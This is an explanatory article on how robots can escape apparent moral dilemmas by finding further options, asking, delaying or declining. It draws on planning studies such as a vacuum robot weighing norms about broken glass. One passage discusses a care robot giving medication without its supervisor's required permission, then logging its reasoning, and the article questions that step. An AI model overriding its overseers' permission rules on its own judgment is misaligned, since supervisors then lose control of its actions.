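# Escaping apparent moral dilemmas in robots: finding further options, asking, delaying and declining

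## What makes a robot's choice look like a moral dilemma

A moral dilemma is a situation in which someone ought to do each of two things but cannot do both. Researchers in machine ethics, the field concerned with moral behaviour in artificial systems, ask what a robot should do in such a situation. They often start from a short list of bad options and look for the least bad. Less often, they first ask whether the robot could find another course of action, ask a person, wait, or decline the task.

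The robot need not be sophisticated for the problem to arise. A vacuum cleaner will do.

### A planning task with broken glass

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, simulated a cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. In one of their scenarios there is broken glass on the floor. Leaving out the robot's battery and docking station, the task comes down to a few facts, a goal and some actions. At the start the glass is in Room 1, the robot is in Room 1 and in good order, and the person is in Room 2, unhurt. The goal is that both rooms be clean. The robot can do three things:

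| Action | When it is possible | What it brings about |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum up the glass | The robot is in Room 1 | The glass is gone and the robot has suffered damage |
| Change rooms | Always | The robot is in the other room |
| Wait | Always | Time passes |

This table is the robot's action model, which describes the actions it can take, when each is possible (the preconditions) and what each brings about (the effects). The plan space is the set of all sequences of actions that the action model allows. For example, the robot might vacuum at once, wait and then vacuum, or go next door and stay there. Even with three actions the plan space is infinite, though most of the plans just add unnecessary steps.

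A norm is a moral, legal or social rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. Kasenberg and Scheutz gave their robot four norms, each weighted by importance. It must keep all rooms clean (weight 1), must not talk to people while they are speaking (5), must avoid damage to itself (200), and must not injure people or let them come to harm (40,000). The first is also the goal of the robot's task. The norms are written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In this notation, G means "at every step from now on", so the cleaning norm is written G *roomsClean*.

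### When every plan breaks a norm

Every possible plan breaks at least one norm. If the robot vacuums up the glass at any point, it damages itself. If it never does, the floor stays dirty and the glass injures the person on every visit to Room 1.

A planner is a program that searches for plans. It turns each norm into an automaton, a simple device that steps through the successive states of the world and tracks whether they satisfy the norm. It then combines these automata with the action model and looks for a way of acting that satisfies all the norms together. Many planners produced nothing useful when they found no such way. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual approach, in which the program finds a strategy that meets the whole specification if there is one, and otherwise reports failure. In the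 vacuum robot's world, where people move about at random, the planner instead tries to maximise the probability of obeying every norm. That probability is zero whatever the robot does, so cleaning up the glass and leaving it there for ever get the same score.

When every option a robot already knows would break a norm, the standard remedy is to choose the least bad one, or the lesser violation. Tůmová and colleagues give the example of a car that must stay in its lane and must not hit anything. To get round a parked car it has to leave the lane, which is a lesser violation than hitting the parked car. In their method, each rule carries a reward, and the planner picks the course of action with the largest total reward from the rules it satisfies.

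Kasenberg and Scheutz charge by the time step. The robot may suspend a norm for as long as it likes, but it pays the norm's weight for every step of the suspension:

cost = Σₜ γᵗ × (sum of the weights of the norms suspended at step t)

The discount factor γ, set at 0.99, makes later violations count slightly less than earlier ones. The person changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step, so ignoring the glass for a single step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001. The penalty for vacuuming it up is only 200, so the robot does that, even though this damages it.

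They then ran a variant with one more row in the action model. If the robot is in the same room as the person, it can warn them about the glass, and they can then walk into Room 1 safely. But the person is on the phone, so warning them breaks the norm about talking. The robot also leaves the glass where it is, so the cleaning duty is never met. The expected cost is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 for the interruption (0.8 is the chance that the call is still going on when the robot arrives) plus 1/(1 − 0.99) for the dirty floor, which comes to 103.96. This is lower than 200, so the robot interrupts the call.

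Much of this depends on the discount factor, γ. Nearly all of the 103.96 comes from the dirty floor. If γ is 0.995, the same arithmetic raises the warning's violation total to 203.98, so the robot goes back to vacuuming up glass. A planner will always produce a lesser violation from the numbers it is given, but someone has to choose those numbers, and Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it is debatable whether one should discount the wrongness of future violations at all.

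Whether a robot faces a dilemma also depends on which norms its designer chooses. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) presents the trolley problem as a planning task. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the model, the bystander can only pull the lever or do nothing. Pulling the lever is permissible if the principle is to bring about the best outcome, and doing nothing is permissible if the principle is to cause no harm. A stricter principle, modelled on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, forbids both causing harm and leaving avoidable harm in place. This principle creates a dilemma because each option leaves a death that the other would have prevented, so no plan is permissible.

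### Apparent and genuine dilemmas

The proof about the glass covered three rows of a table, so it holds for the actual room only if the table leaves nothing out. A dilemma is apparent if every option the agent has considered so far breaks some norm, and genuine if every option that exists does. An agent may be unable to tell which of the two it is in. Kasenberg, Sarathy and colleagues (2018) call this a quasi-dilemma in *Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents*.

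Philosophers draw a similar but not identical distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* calls a conflict epistemic when the agent does not know which of two duties takes precedence. It calls a conflict ontological when neither duty takes precedence, so more knowledge would not help. The standard example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student in occupied France, torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who had no other comfort. Some say his conflict is epistemic, because he would know what to do if he knew how much difference he would make to the war. Others say the two duties weigh the same.

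Either way, the student knows his options but not how to rank them. The vacuum robot is in the opposite position, because its designers have specified the ranking precisely but it may not know all its options. One kind of ignorance can occur without the other, and better weights won't help a robot that is unaware of an option.

"Genuine" is also a stricter word in philosophy. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man who has borrowed a weapon from a friend. The friend, now out of his mind, wants it back. Returning what one owes is a duty, but preventing harm plainly matters more, so most philosophers would not call this a genuine dilemma. For a robot the looser sense is more useful. The weaker norm is still broken, and the person on the losing end may want to know why. (Plato's borrower has an easier way out in any case. He can return the weapon later, when his friend has recovered.)

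Philosophers have long disagreed about whether there are any genuine dilemmas in the strict sense. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory would not allow them. The hardest case for that view is William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp orders a mother to choose which of her two children will die, and says that both will die if she refuses. Opponents of dilemmas reply that Sophie's duty is to save one child or the other, and that she does no wrong in doing so. A robot designer does not have to settle this disagreement, because on both views every option open to Sophie ends with a child's death, and the story rules out finding another that does not.

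Most situations come with no such guarantee. The encyclopedia mentions one proposal for these cases, from the philosopher Holbo, that the logical principles ruling out dilemmas hold only in ideal worlds. In our world they serve as a rule of thumb that an agent whose duties conflict should look for a permissible option, though there may be none.

### The medication robot

*Think and Do the Right Thing* (Scheutz and Malle, 2014) describes a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It prepares food, makes sure the patient takes the right medicine, and alerts a remote supervisor if the patient's health gets worse. It must keep the patient's pain as low as possible, and it must get the supervisor's permission before giving any medication.

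One morning, after a very bad night, the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot notices the patient's expression and offers to help find a more comfortable position in bed, but the patient asks for pain medication instead. The robot tries more than once to reach the supervisor, but nobody answers, perhaps because the wireless connection is down. The robot knows that the drug is appropriate and would have no medical side effects. Giving it would break the rule about permission, but withholding it would leave the patient in pain for no good reason.

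Scheutz and Malle set this out in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Without permission, the robot ought not to give the drug. If the patient is in pain, it ought to give the drug. In this case the robot has no permission and the patient is in pain, so it ought to give the drug and ought not to give it, and it cannot do both. They think such cases arise easily. If both doing something and not doing it will hurt somebody, an order to do it or an order not to do it is enough to put a robot in a dilemma.

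Scheutz and Malle also note that the robot might reason its way out of the dilemma. According to a dictum usually credited to Kant, "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The robot cannot get permission while the connection is down, so its duty to get permission lapses. They suggest that the robot can then also drop the ban on giving the drug without permission, and keep a record of its reasoning to show the supervisor afterwards.

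That last step seems too quick, because the robot can comply with the ban by leaving the drug in the cupboard. There may be a good case for setting the ban aside, but it would have to depend on what the supervisor's rule is for and whether it was meant to cover a morning like this one. "Ought implies can" does not settle that. Scheutz and Malle suggest that a human carer's decision would depend instead on how bad the pain is, how much the carer feels for the patient, how willing the carer is to ignore a strict order, and whether the carer could justify doing so later.

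### Four exits

So far the robot has two options, and each breaks a norm. Instead of settling for one of them straight away, it might look for further options, ask, delay or decline.

A robot can look for a third option, one outside the set it first considered that breaks no norms or only less important ones. Warning the person about the glass was an option of the second kind, because it interrupted a phone call and left the floor dirty. The medication robot tries a third option at the start, when it offers to move the patient. If moving had eased the pain enough, the robot would not have needed the drug or anyone's permission. The patient wanted the drug, and Scheutz and Malle do not say whether moving would have helped.

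The robot can turn to a person, either by asking or by deferring. Asking means seeking information while keeping the decision, as when the robot asks the patient where it hurts. If it calls the supervisor for permission, it is deferring, because the supervisor's answer settles the matter. In this story, the failed connection prevents the robot from deferring to the supervisor. It can still ask the patient, who is awake and in the room, but nothing the patient says will count as the supervisor's permission.

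Delaying means postponing the choice to gain time for search, information or an answer. Sometimes waiting is enough to resolve the dilemma. In another of Kasenberg and Scheutz's scenarios, the vacuum robot finds a puddle that would damage it but will evaporate in three time steps. Waiting carries a penalty of 2.97 for neglected cleaning, compared with 200 for the damage. Waiting beside glass would only add to the penalty, because glass does not evaporate.

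The medication case falls in between, because the connection may come back but the pain continues in the meantime. The effect of delaying depends largely on the system's fallback, which is what it does by default when it cannot continue or is waiting for an answer. A car might stop, but the medication robot leaves the drug where it is, so while it delays, it is already carrying out one of its two bad options.

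Declining is refusing or stopping the task, normally with a reason given. The robot could tell the patient that it may not give the drug without permission and that it cannot reach the supervisor. The patient would then know the reason but would still be in pain. Declining gets the robot out of its dilemma only if its duty to relieve pain ends when it stops the task, and nothing in Scheutz and Malle's description suggests that it does. Sophie's position is worse, because the guard has made refusal the option that causes the most deaths.

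A way out of the dilemma can also appear or disappear while the robot is still deciding. For example, the robot can defer to the supervisor if the supervisor answers the sixth call, but it can no longer ask the patient if the patient loses consciousness before then.

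## The argument that the dilemma often lies in the robot's model

When a planner finds that every plan breaks a norm, the result applies only to the plans its action model allows. The robot may be able to take actions that the model leaves out. Several philosophers and roboticists therefore argue that a robot should look for another option before it settles for the lesser violation, which is advice that predates robots.

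### Looking for a way out in ethics

Philippa Foot gave a version of this argument in *Moral Realism and Moral Dilemma* (1983), a reply to the philosopher Bernard Williams. Williams had argued that moral judgements differ from judgements of fact. When two beliefs conflict, we have to give one up, but when one obligation overrides another, the overridden obligation leaves what he called a remainder. Foot agreed that, in one sense of "obligation", a person can have two that cannot both be met. She thought this had no bearing on whether moral judgements can be true, since social engagements clash too. She also said, in a passage Kasenberg and colleagues quote, that in many dilemmas the agent has to "rack his brains for a way out" before calling the conflict real.

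Ruth Barcan Marcus, in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), wanted people to prevent moral dilemmas before they arise. She thought that some dilemmas are real, such as that of a doctor whose two patients need attention equally and who can save only one. Greenspan (1983) takes her to mean that the doctor's problem goes beyond uncertainty about which patient to save. The rules are still consistent in Marcus's sense, because there is a possible world in which people can obey all of them all the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this is little comfort to a defence lawyer, who must keep a client's secrets and be candid with the court, in a world where clients commit perjury. But Marcus concluded that if circumstances without conflict are possible, people should arrange their lives and institutions to bring them about as far as they can, for example by putting a second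 doctor on a hospital's night shift.

That advice doesn't help the doctor who is alone tonight, but it may be the most useful advice in this literature for robots, because designers decide so much about a robot's circumstances in advance. The medication robot's dilemma arose when it could not reach its supervisor, and a second phone number might have prevented it.

Engineering ethics has its own version of this argument. In *Ethics as Design*, Whitbeck (2012) argues that people with a moral problem have to come up with possible responses as well as evaluate them. She thinks a moral problem is more like an engineering design problem, where the engineer has to come up with designs, than a decision problem, where the options are given. *The Moral Designer*, a review of work in the field, contrasts her view with a textbook method called line drawing, in which the agent places possible answers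 on several scales and looks for the best combination of positions. The agent needs to have possible answers before using this method.

Kasenberg and colleagues cite three more writers in applied ethics who give similar advice. Anthony Weston treats ethics as creative problem-solving. Patricia Werhane, who writes about moral imagination in business, wants people to get beyond the conceptual scheme in which they first saw a problem. Rushworth Kidder recommends looking for "trilemma" options, a third way between the two on offer.

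### Amy and the druggist

The best-known example of someone looking for a third option is an eleven-year-old girl's answer to a story that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg used to measure moral development. In the story, a woman is dying and a druggist has a medicine that could save her. It costs him $200 to make and he charges $2,000. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half of that. Kohlberg asked people whether Heinz should steal the drug, and why.

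*Images of Relationship* (Gilligan, 2005), a chapter reprinted from Gilligan's 1982 book *In a Different Voice*, compares how two children from the same class answered whether Heinz should steal a drug for his sick wife. Jake was sure he should, because a life is worth more than money. He described the dilemma as "sort of like a math problem with humans". Amy thought there might be "other ways besides stealing it", such as a loan. She said Heinz shouldn't steal, but his wife shouldn't die either. If he went to jail, she said, his wife might fall ill again and he couldn't get her more of the drug. Amy wanted Heinz and the druggist to talk it out.

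The interviewer kept repeating the questions, and Amy became less and less sure of herself. Her answers scored a full stage below Jake's on Kohlberg's scale. In Gilligan's view, the interviewer was asking whether Heinz should act, assuming that acting meant stealing, while Amy assumed that he should act and was working out how. Gilligan saw her apparent evasion as "a search for a more adequate solution".

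In the usual wording of the story, Heinz has already tried to borrow from everyone he knows, and the druggist has already refused to lower the price or let him pay later. Kohlberg had therefore ruled out most of Amy's suggestions as answers to his puzzle. They are still rather good advice for a real husband, because a druggist who refuses on Monday may relent on Tuesday, and nobody has promised a real husband that his list of options is complete. A robot on a ward or in a kitchen is in the same position as the real husband.

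### Hicks on robots

The philosopher Dan Hicks applied this line of thought to robots in a blog post, *Virtue Ethics for Robots* (2014). He criticised what he called the principle-based approach, in which one first finds the correct ethical principles and then applies them to the situation. He objected that it generally assumes the possible courses of action are fixed and known in advance, though he admitted that he did not know the robot ethics literature well.

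He discussed two cases. In one, an automated soldier is pursuing an enemy squad that has barricaded itself in a small building with a dozen children. If the soldier attacks, children may die, and if it keeps its distance, the squad may escape. In the other, an automated car is carrying a passenger down a narrow street when a child runs out between two parked cars. The car cannot brake in time, but it can either hit the child or swerve into the parked cars and put the passenger at risk.

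Hicks then pointed out that the soldier has more than two options. It could use smoke to drive everybody out of the building, call for support, or rush in and rely on its reaction times to disable the squad before any child is hurt. Finding such options takes what he called tactical creativity, which draws on the particulars of the situation and can only happen on the spot. He distinguished this from strategic creativity, which produces new approaches to general kinds of situation and which a robot's designers can exercise in advance. Hicks feared that robots would have only the approaches their designers had thought of, and so would do more unnecessary harm than a creative human.

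Strikingly, he found three further options for the soldier and none for the car. The soldier has time to look for them because the squad is staying where it is for the moment, while the car has perhaps a second. If the car can avoid the dilemma at all, it is probably by being designed to drive more slowly past parked cars, not by improvising. The soldier's options are also more problematic than they look. Rushing an armed squad in a room full of children risks the children's lives, and its appeal depends entirely on how good the reaction times are.

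Hicks took his idea of the uncreative robot from popular culture. It accurately describes the vacuum robot, whose list of actions is short and fixed, but is much less accurate for a robot with a language model, because the model can at least suggest actions that no designer listed.

### The argument step by step

Kasenberg and colleagues built on Hicks's post and made the idea more precise. Their argument comes to this:

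1. A robot faces an apparent dilemma when every course of action it knows breaks some norm.
2. A robot usually knows only some of the courses of action open to it.
3. Among those it does not know, there may be one that breaks no norm, or only less important ones.
4. If there is one and the robot settles for the lesser violation, it breaks a norm that it could have kept.
5. Designers ought to minimise the extent to which their robots break norms.
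6. So designers should build robots that look for another course of action before settling, as far as time and risk allow.

The argument starts from their definition of a quasi-dilemma, a situation in which the agent is aware of several courses of action that each violate some of its moral requirements, and is not immediately aware of any course that satisfies them all. Doing nothing can count as one of the courses. The known courses must violate different requirements, because otherwise the agent would not have conflicting reasons for choosing between them. "Not aware" means roughly that the agent cannot call a solution to mind, though it might recognise one at once if somebody suggested it.

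A quasi-dilemma may or may not have a solution. Whether a robot is in one depends on what it knows, so one robot can be in a quasi-dilemma while another in the same room has already found a solution.

Kasenberg and colleagues give two reasons why a robot might know only some of its options. The plan space may be too large to search, as it is for a robot with many joints, each of which can move in countless ways. Or the robot may lack some fact about the world, such as the location of an emergency brake. Both reasons apply in their main example. A train's brakes have failed, and it is heading for five workers. A switch would send it down another track, where there is one worker, and the junction is ten seconds away. The cab is full of buttons and levers, some of which the driver has never tried.

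What a driver doesn't know affects how the driver can search for a solution. A driver who knows what all the controls do can run through combinations mentally without changing anything, but one who doesn't has to try them physically. Physical search is riskier because it can make matters worse or even destroy a solution that was there. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that in some of these cases it may be best to treat the situation as a dilemma after all. But some physical attempts, such as shouting and waving at the workers, are so unlikely to do harm that they may be obligatory.

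The vacuum robot's ignorance does not fit either reason well. If its action model does not include warning people, none of the plans it can generate will include a warning, however long it searches and however well it knows the room. Someone or something has to add that action to the model. Kasenberg and colleagues come close to this point when they suggest treating quasi-dilemmas as a type of "MacGyver problem", in which an agent must go beyond its initial model of actions and states to reach its goal.

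The weakest step is the third, that an unknown option may be better than the known ones. It is hard to deny that this may be so, but to claim that a robot's dilemmas *often* lie in its model, one needs to know how often a better option exists and how often a robot could find it. Kasenberg and colleagues estimate neither. They argue by analogy with people, who also have a vast range of possible plans and partial information, and who sometimes get out of moral difficulties by being clever.

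In their other example, a military drone has found a terrorist who is about to kill twelve people, but the drone's weapon would also hit four civilians standing nearby. A program that only decides whether to fire has two bad options. The drone might instead try to draw the terrorist away from the civilians, or look for another angle of attack. Whether the lure would work depends on the terrorist's state of mind, and the drone may have to try it to find out. Kasenberg and colleagues say that even an outside observer may be unable to tell whether this case has a solution.

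The argument still holds with "sometimes" in place of "often", provided that looking for further options takes little effort. One can also dispute the step about designers, because a designer may prefer a robot that predictably breaks a minor norm to one that improvises. That preference seems sensible for an armed drone. Kasenberg and colleagues state the step as a conditional (*if* designers ought to minimise violations), and they would presumably answer that the robot should weigh the risk of improvising.

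### The broken glass again

The vacuum robot is a good test of the argument because its costs are explicit. In the version where the robot vacuums up the glass, Kasenberg and Scheutz stipulate that it cannot warn the person. Vacuuming costs 200, and ignoring the glass for a single step costs at least 5,001. The question is what would change if the robot could give a warning.

In the vacuuming version, the robot should still vacuum even if it could also give the warning from the phone-call version. To give that warning, the robot has to be in the same room as the person, and getting there takes one step. In the phone-call version, the trip is safe only because the person is on the phone and, by another stipulation, does not change rooms during a call. In the vacuuming version, nobody is on the phone. The person may walk into Room 1 while the robot is on its way to Room 2, so the trip is as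 bad as ignoring the glass for a step.

Suppose the robot has a louder voice and can warn the person from where it is, without losing a step. Suppose also that the person may come with a broom and sweep up the glass, which only the robot can do in the original. If the warning removes all the risk, the only penalty left is 1 per step for the dirty floor. Without discounting, waiting up to 199 steps for the person to sweep would be better than vacuuming. With the discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty never exceeds 100, so waiting is better even if the person never comes.

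Now suppose that 1% of the risk remains, perhaps because people forget warnings. Each step then costs 1 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 51 before discounting, and the result is quite different:

| What the robot does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Vacuums at once | 200 |
| Warns, no risk left, glass stays for ever | 100 |
| Warns, 1% of the risk left, broom comes after 3 steps | 151.48 |
| Warns, 1% of the risk left, broom comes after 4 steps | 200.96 |
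| Warns, 1% of the risk left, glass stays for ever | 5,100 |

A warning that removes 99% of the danger therefore gives the person three steps to fetch a broom. If the person has not brought it by then and the robot vacuums after all, the robot's total penalty is about 346, much worse than if it had vacuumed at the start. Leaving the glass there permanently would be the better choice only if the warning removed all but one part in 5,000 of the risk, because the injury norm has so much weight that even a small fraction of the risk adds a large penalty.

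These sums support the argument in one respect, because whether the robot should damage itself depends on whether its designers put a particular row in the table. They also limit the argument, because no additional row would give the robot an option that breaks no norm. The cleaning norm requires clean rooms at every step and the glass is on the floor at the first, so a warning can only replace one lesser violation with a smaller one.

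The calculation also affects when the robot should look for other options. In the simulation, the program computes its plan before the robot takes its first step, so planning carries no penalty. If looking for another option took even one step, it would add a penalty of 5,001 and save at most 200. A robot that had to discover the warning on the spot should therefore vacuum up the glass immediately, and its designers should give the next model a louder voice.

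Kasenberg and colleagues cite the vacuum study as an example of work in simulated worlds so small and well understood that one can determine conclusively whether a problem has a solution. This is true of the simulated world, but Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that they assume complete knowledge of how actions change that world, which a robot rarely has in practice.

### Trolley cases close the exits on purpose

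One objection is that this argument misses the point of moral dilemmas. A philosopher who describes a runaway trolley wants to know whether it is permissible to kill one person to save five, and someone who answers that they would derail the trolley hasn't addressed that question. Kasenberg and colleagues agree with this, and think that critics who call trolley problems unrealistic often misunderstand what the problems are for, which is to bring out features of human moral judgement in a deliberately artificial setting.

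The objection is right about thought experiments, and right that a robot needs some way of ranking bad options. Kasenberg and colleagues' own proposal relies on such a ranking, since a robot that finds nothing better in time has to take the least immoral action it has seen so far. Research on trolley cases may help with that ranking.

Someone who writes a thought experiment can guarantee that there are only two options, but a robot's designer cannot. A robot's program that treats its list of options as complete therefore relies on an unjustified assumption. We also learn very little about whether a robot would notice another option from how well it ranks two it has been given.

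### Stopping without proof

A more serious objection is that a robot may not know when to stop looking for a solution. It can be certain whether a quasi-dilemma has one only by finding it or by checking every possible plan and showing that none works. Kasenberg and colleagues say that checking every plan is not feasible in general, so a robot that kept looking until it was certain might never stop. They add that picking out the plans that might matter morally may be an instance of the frame problem, the notoriously hard problem of telling which of countless facts are relevant to a task.

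They answer that nobody should expect a robot to solve every solvable case. It should search as well as current methods allow, use good rules of thumb to decide where to look, and stop while there is still time to act. That seems right as far as it goes. The argument doesn't depend on proving that there is no way out of the dilemma.

Their advice on how long to look is less convincing. They say that when the search is purely mental, a robot should probably continue until it has to act. This works for the train, where thinking during the ten seconds before the junction does no harm. But the glass has no deadline, so a robot following the advice would go on thinking while people walked through the glass and risked injury at every step. When waiting carries a risk, the robot has to weigh it against the chance of finding a better option and how much better that option would be, which may mean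 not searching at all.

Because the robot stops searching without proving that no other option exists, it can truthfully report only that it found none in the time it had.

### Conflicts that leave regret

The remaining objection comes from philosophers who think some conflicts are tragic. 3:16 AM's *Ruth Barcan Marcus and Modality (7)* draws from Marcus the lesson that serious commitments and the conflicts they lead to reveal an irresolvable tragedy in life. On this view, treating a dilemma as a failure of imagination is shallow, because sometimes there is no further option to find and the agent does wrong whatever it does.

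Defenders of this view often appeal to how people feel afterwards. If Sartre's student joins the Free French, he will feel guilty about leaving his mother, and if he stays with her, he will feel guilty about staying. His guilt seems proper in both cases. If guilt is proper only when one has done wrong, he does wrong either way.

A good reply, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that some bad feeling is appropriate but may be regret, which does not imply wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will intensely regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the student's feeling must be guilt assumes what the argument was meant to prove. The difference between regret and guilt matters if calling an act wrong means condemning the person who did it, as *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) assumes. A quasi-dilemma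 is a case of not knowing, so finding a way out of one does not show that there are no tragic conflicts.

The argument for looking for further options is compatible with the existence of tragic dilemmas, because it concerns what an agent should do before concluding that it is in one. If anything, those who take tragic conflicts most seriously should be the most eager to check. The philosopher Lisa Tessman holds that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that breaking them causes a loss that no one should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. It would be terrible to cause such a loss and then discover that another option had been available.

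Hicks also worries that robots feel no regret and so respond to dilemmas callously, and he would like them to be capable of regret. But much of what people owe each other after a conflict does not depend on a feeling. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought that someone who breaks a minor promise to help a person in need should still make it up to the person they let down. A robot can report what it did, why it did it, and what damage resulted. Even if an apology from a robot vacuum cleaner may have little value, such a report is very useful to somebody who can change the robot's action model.

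Some philosophers, including Aquinas and Alan Donagan, also distinguish conflicts that people bring on themselves from those that the world imposes. A person who knowingly makes two incompatible promises has caused their own dilemma. The distinction is harder to apply to robots, because the robot faces the conflict but its designers may have caused it. If the designers left out a warning that would have been easy to include, they are to blame even if the robot did the best it could with what it had.

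### A benchmark without exits

Researchers still test artificial agents mostly on choices between bad options fixed in advance. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 trolley-style problems for agents that learn by trial and reward. Each takes place on a grid with tracks, trolleys, levers and characters, who may be humans, animals or robots. The agent's only actions are to move in one of four directions, stay where it is, or interact, which flips a lever or pushes a character one square.

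The benchmark scores an agent against a ranking of norms, with weights that make a small improvement on a higher norm count for more than everything below it. In one problem, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley towards three people, or push one person into its path. Suppose the ranking puts "do not personally harm anyone" above "minimise harm", with weights of 200 and 1. Doing nothing scores 0.995, diverting the trolley 0.997 and pushing the person 0.004. A score of 1 would require that nobody dies, which none of the three options achieves. Doing nothing comes within half a percentage point of a perfect score even though five people die, so a high score does not show that the agent found a way out of the dilemma.

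Rosen and colleagues do not identify any of the 98 problems as having a solution that breaks no norm, and they describe no test for one. They do list the norms relevant to each problem, counting a norm as relevant if at least two ways of behaving would score differently on it. This does not show whether any single way of behaving satisfies all the relevant norms together. In the classic switch problem with human characters, the only relevant norm is to minimise the number of humans harmed, so no norms conflict and the agent only has to count how many humans each option would harm.

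The available actions might allow a rescue in some layouts, since an agent that can push a person onto the track might also be able to push one off it. But the benchmark gives no separate credit for finding such a move, so an agent that never looked for one could still get the top score. The strict ranking also limits how far the benchmark can represent tragic dilemmas, in which the conflicting norms have equal force, as Rosen and colleagues acknowledge.

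## Planning programs that look for another option

A robot can get more options if it searches further among the plans its action model already allows, or if someone or something adds to the model. Planning programs have always done this kind of search. Adding to the model is harder, and a program designed to do it for moral dilemmas relied on people for the difficult part.

### Lying to Mr Smith

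In *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot*, Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues (2019) describe this program, which they wrote for Immanuel, a robot that discusses moral dilemmas with people. In one dilemma, a robot works for Mr Smith, a sick elderly man who needs more exercise but is very hard to motivate. The robot considers falsely telling him that its employer will fire it if it can't motivate him.

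The model of this situation represents two things, whether Mr Smith is motivated and whether he is healthy. At the start he is neither. The robot can always either lie, which makes him motivated, or do nothing. If he is motivated at time 1, he becomes healthy without further action by the robot. The model leaves out the exercise. Lying has a value of −1, good health 3 and poor health −3, while being motivated or unmotivated has a value of 0.

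The program has three tests for a plan. The deontological test rules out any plan that contains an action with a negative value. The utilitarian test requires the final state to be at least as good as every other state the robot could reach. The Asimovian test, the strict principle from the trolley problem, rules out a plan that ends with something bad if another plan would have avoided it. Lindner and colleagues then added an action, shown in the last row of the table, in which the robot reminds Mr Smith how great life is with his grandchildren.

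| Plan | Deontological test | Utilitarian test | Asimovian test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | Fails, because lying has value −1 | Passes, with a final value of 3 | Passes, because nothing bad remains |
| Do nothing | Passes | Fails, with a final value of −3 | Fails, because lying would have avoided the poor health |
| Remind | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the model, reminding is identical to lying except that its value is 0. It motivates Mr Smith, and he becomes healthy without anyone telling him anything false. The robot no longer needs to lie, although lying would still pass the utilitarian and Asimovian tests because they depend only on how things end up.

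The robot would not normally get as far as the reminder under this procedure. It starts with one principle and looks for a plan that passes that principle's test. If it finds one, it carries it out. If every plan fails, it either declares that the choice makes no difference or constructs a new situation with a permissible plan. But each of the three tests permits one of Mr Smith's two original plans, so the robot would stop there. Lindner and colleagues apply the tests to three dilemmas, and of the nine combinations, only the Asimovian test in a trolley problem set in a coal mine leaves the robot without a permissible plan. To make the robot look for the reminder, its designers would have to require a plan that passes all three tests at once.

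They would also have to think of the reminder themselves. Lindner and colleagues say that people had to model both the original situations and the creative ones by hand, and that generating new ones automatically is still a challenge. People in an online study mostly found the creative robot the most appealing, but the program was checking an idea that a person had already had. That person also assumed that the reminder would work, which is questionable because the man is very hard to motivate and somebody has presumably mentioned his grandchildren to him before.

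### Which changes find a way out

Lindner and colleagues allow four changes: adding an action, postponing an event, adding a variable and changing a value. Each can produce a plan that passes the tests, but they are not equally useful to someone actually in the dilemma.

Changing a value is the most suspicious modification. If someone changes the value of lying from −1 to 0, lying passes all three tests, but the robot still tells Mr Smith the same lie. Lindner and colleagues describe this change as explaining that some bad consequence isn't as bad as it seemed. Sometimes that will be correct, because designers do misjudge values, but even then the robot only ranks its existing options better and doesn't gain a new one.

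Their example of postponing an event is a trolley that moves more slowly, which gives someone time to attempt a rescue. Editing the model does not slow down a real trolley. If the robot can slow it, that action is the way out, and the later arrival is its effect. Changing the timing in the model is also legitimate if the original timing was wrong.

Adding a variable to the model may or may not provide a real way out of a dilemma. In the story of Heinz and the druggist, Lindner and colleagues suggest adding health insurance for everyone. They see a dilemma as a burden that the failures of society put on an individual, so their suggestion is addressed to society, much like Marcus's advice to arrange institutions so that conflicts don't arise. Insurance might well spare people like Heinz the choice in future, but it doesn't get his wife the medicine she needs now. A new variable can also record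 something true that the model left out, such as a train's emergency brake. If the model also includes an action for pulling the brake, that could be a real way out.

New actions are the most promising change, but like the other changes, they must make the model describe the world more accurately. For a new action, this means that the robot can perform it and that it has the effects described in the model. The three tests don't check this, because they take the model as given. A program free to make any of the four changes, guided only by these tests, could escape every dilemma by setting all the values to zero.

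### MacGyver problems

Sarathy and Scheutz (2017), in *The MacGyver Test*, give a more general account of what a robot needs to discover. They named the test after a television secret agent who escapes danger using paper clips and rubber bands. They define a MacGyver problem using two planning models. The first, called the world, contains everything that a certain kind of robot could perceive and do, and the second, called the robot's subdomain, contains only the part that the robot is currently aware of. In a MacGyver problem, the robot can reach its goal in the world but not in its subdomain.

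In the first example, a robot has to move a block without touching it. The robot initially knows only how to reach for, grasp, lift, carry and release things, so every plan it can make involves touching the block. There is also a towel. If the robot discovers that a towel can cover a block and that it can push things, it can cover the block and push both to the right place. The ban on touching works just like a norm, so this is a small quasi-dilemma in which the robot seems to have to either break the rule or abandon the task.

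Their other example suggests how a robot might make such discoveries. The robot has to tighten a screw, but the screwdriver is missing. Its description of the action has a slot that only a tool can fill. If the robot lets any object fill the slot, it can consider a coin. If the screw is in a recess that the coin can't reach, the robot can hold the coin in a pair of pliers.

In some apparent dilemmas, the robot already has all the actions it needs but has not yet found the right sequence. These are not MacGyver problems. A faster planner would help with them, but not with the vacuum robot's missing warning.

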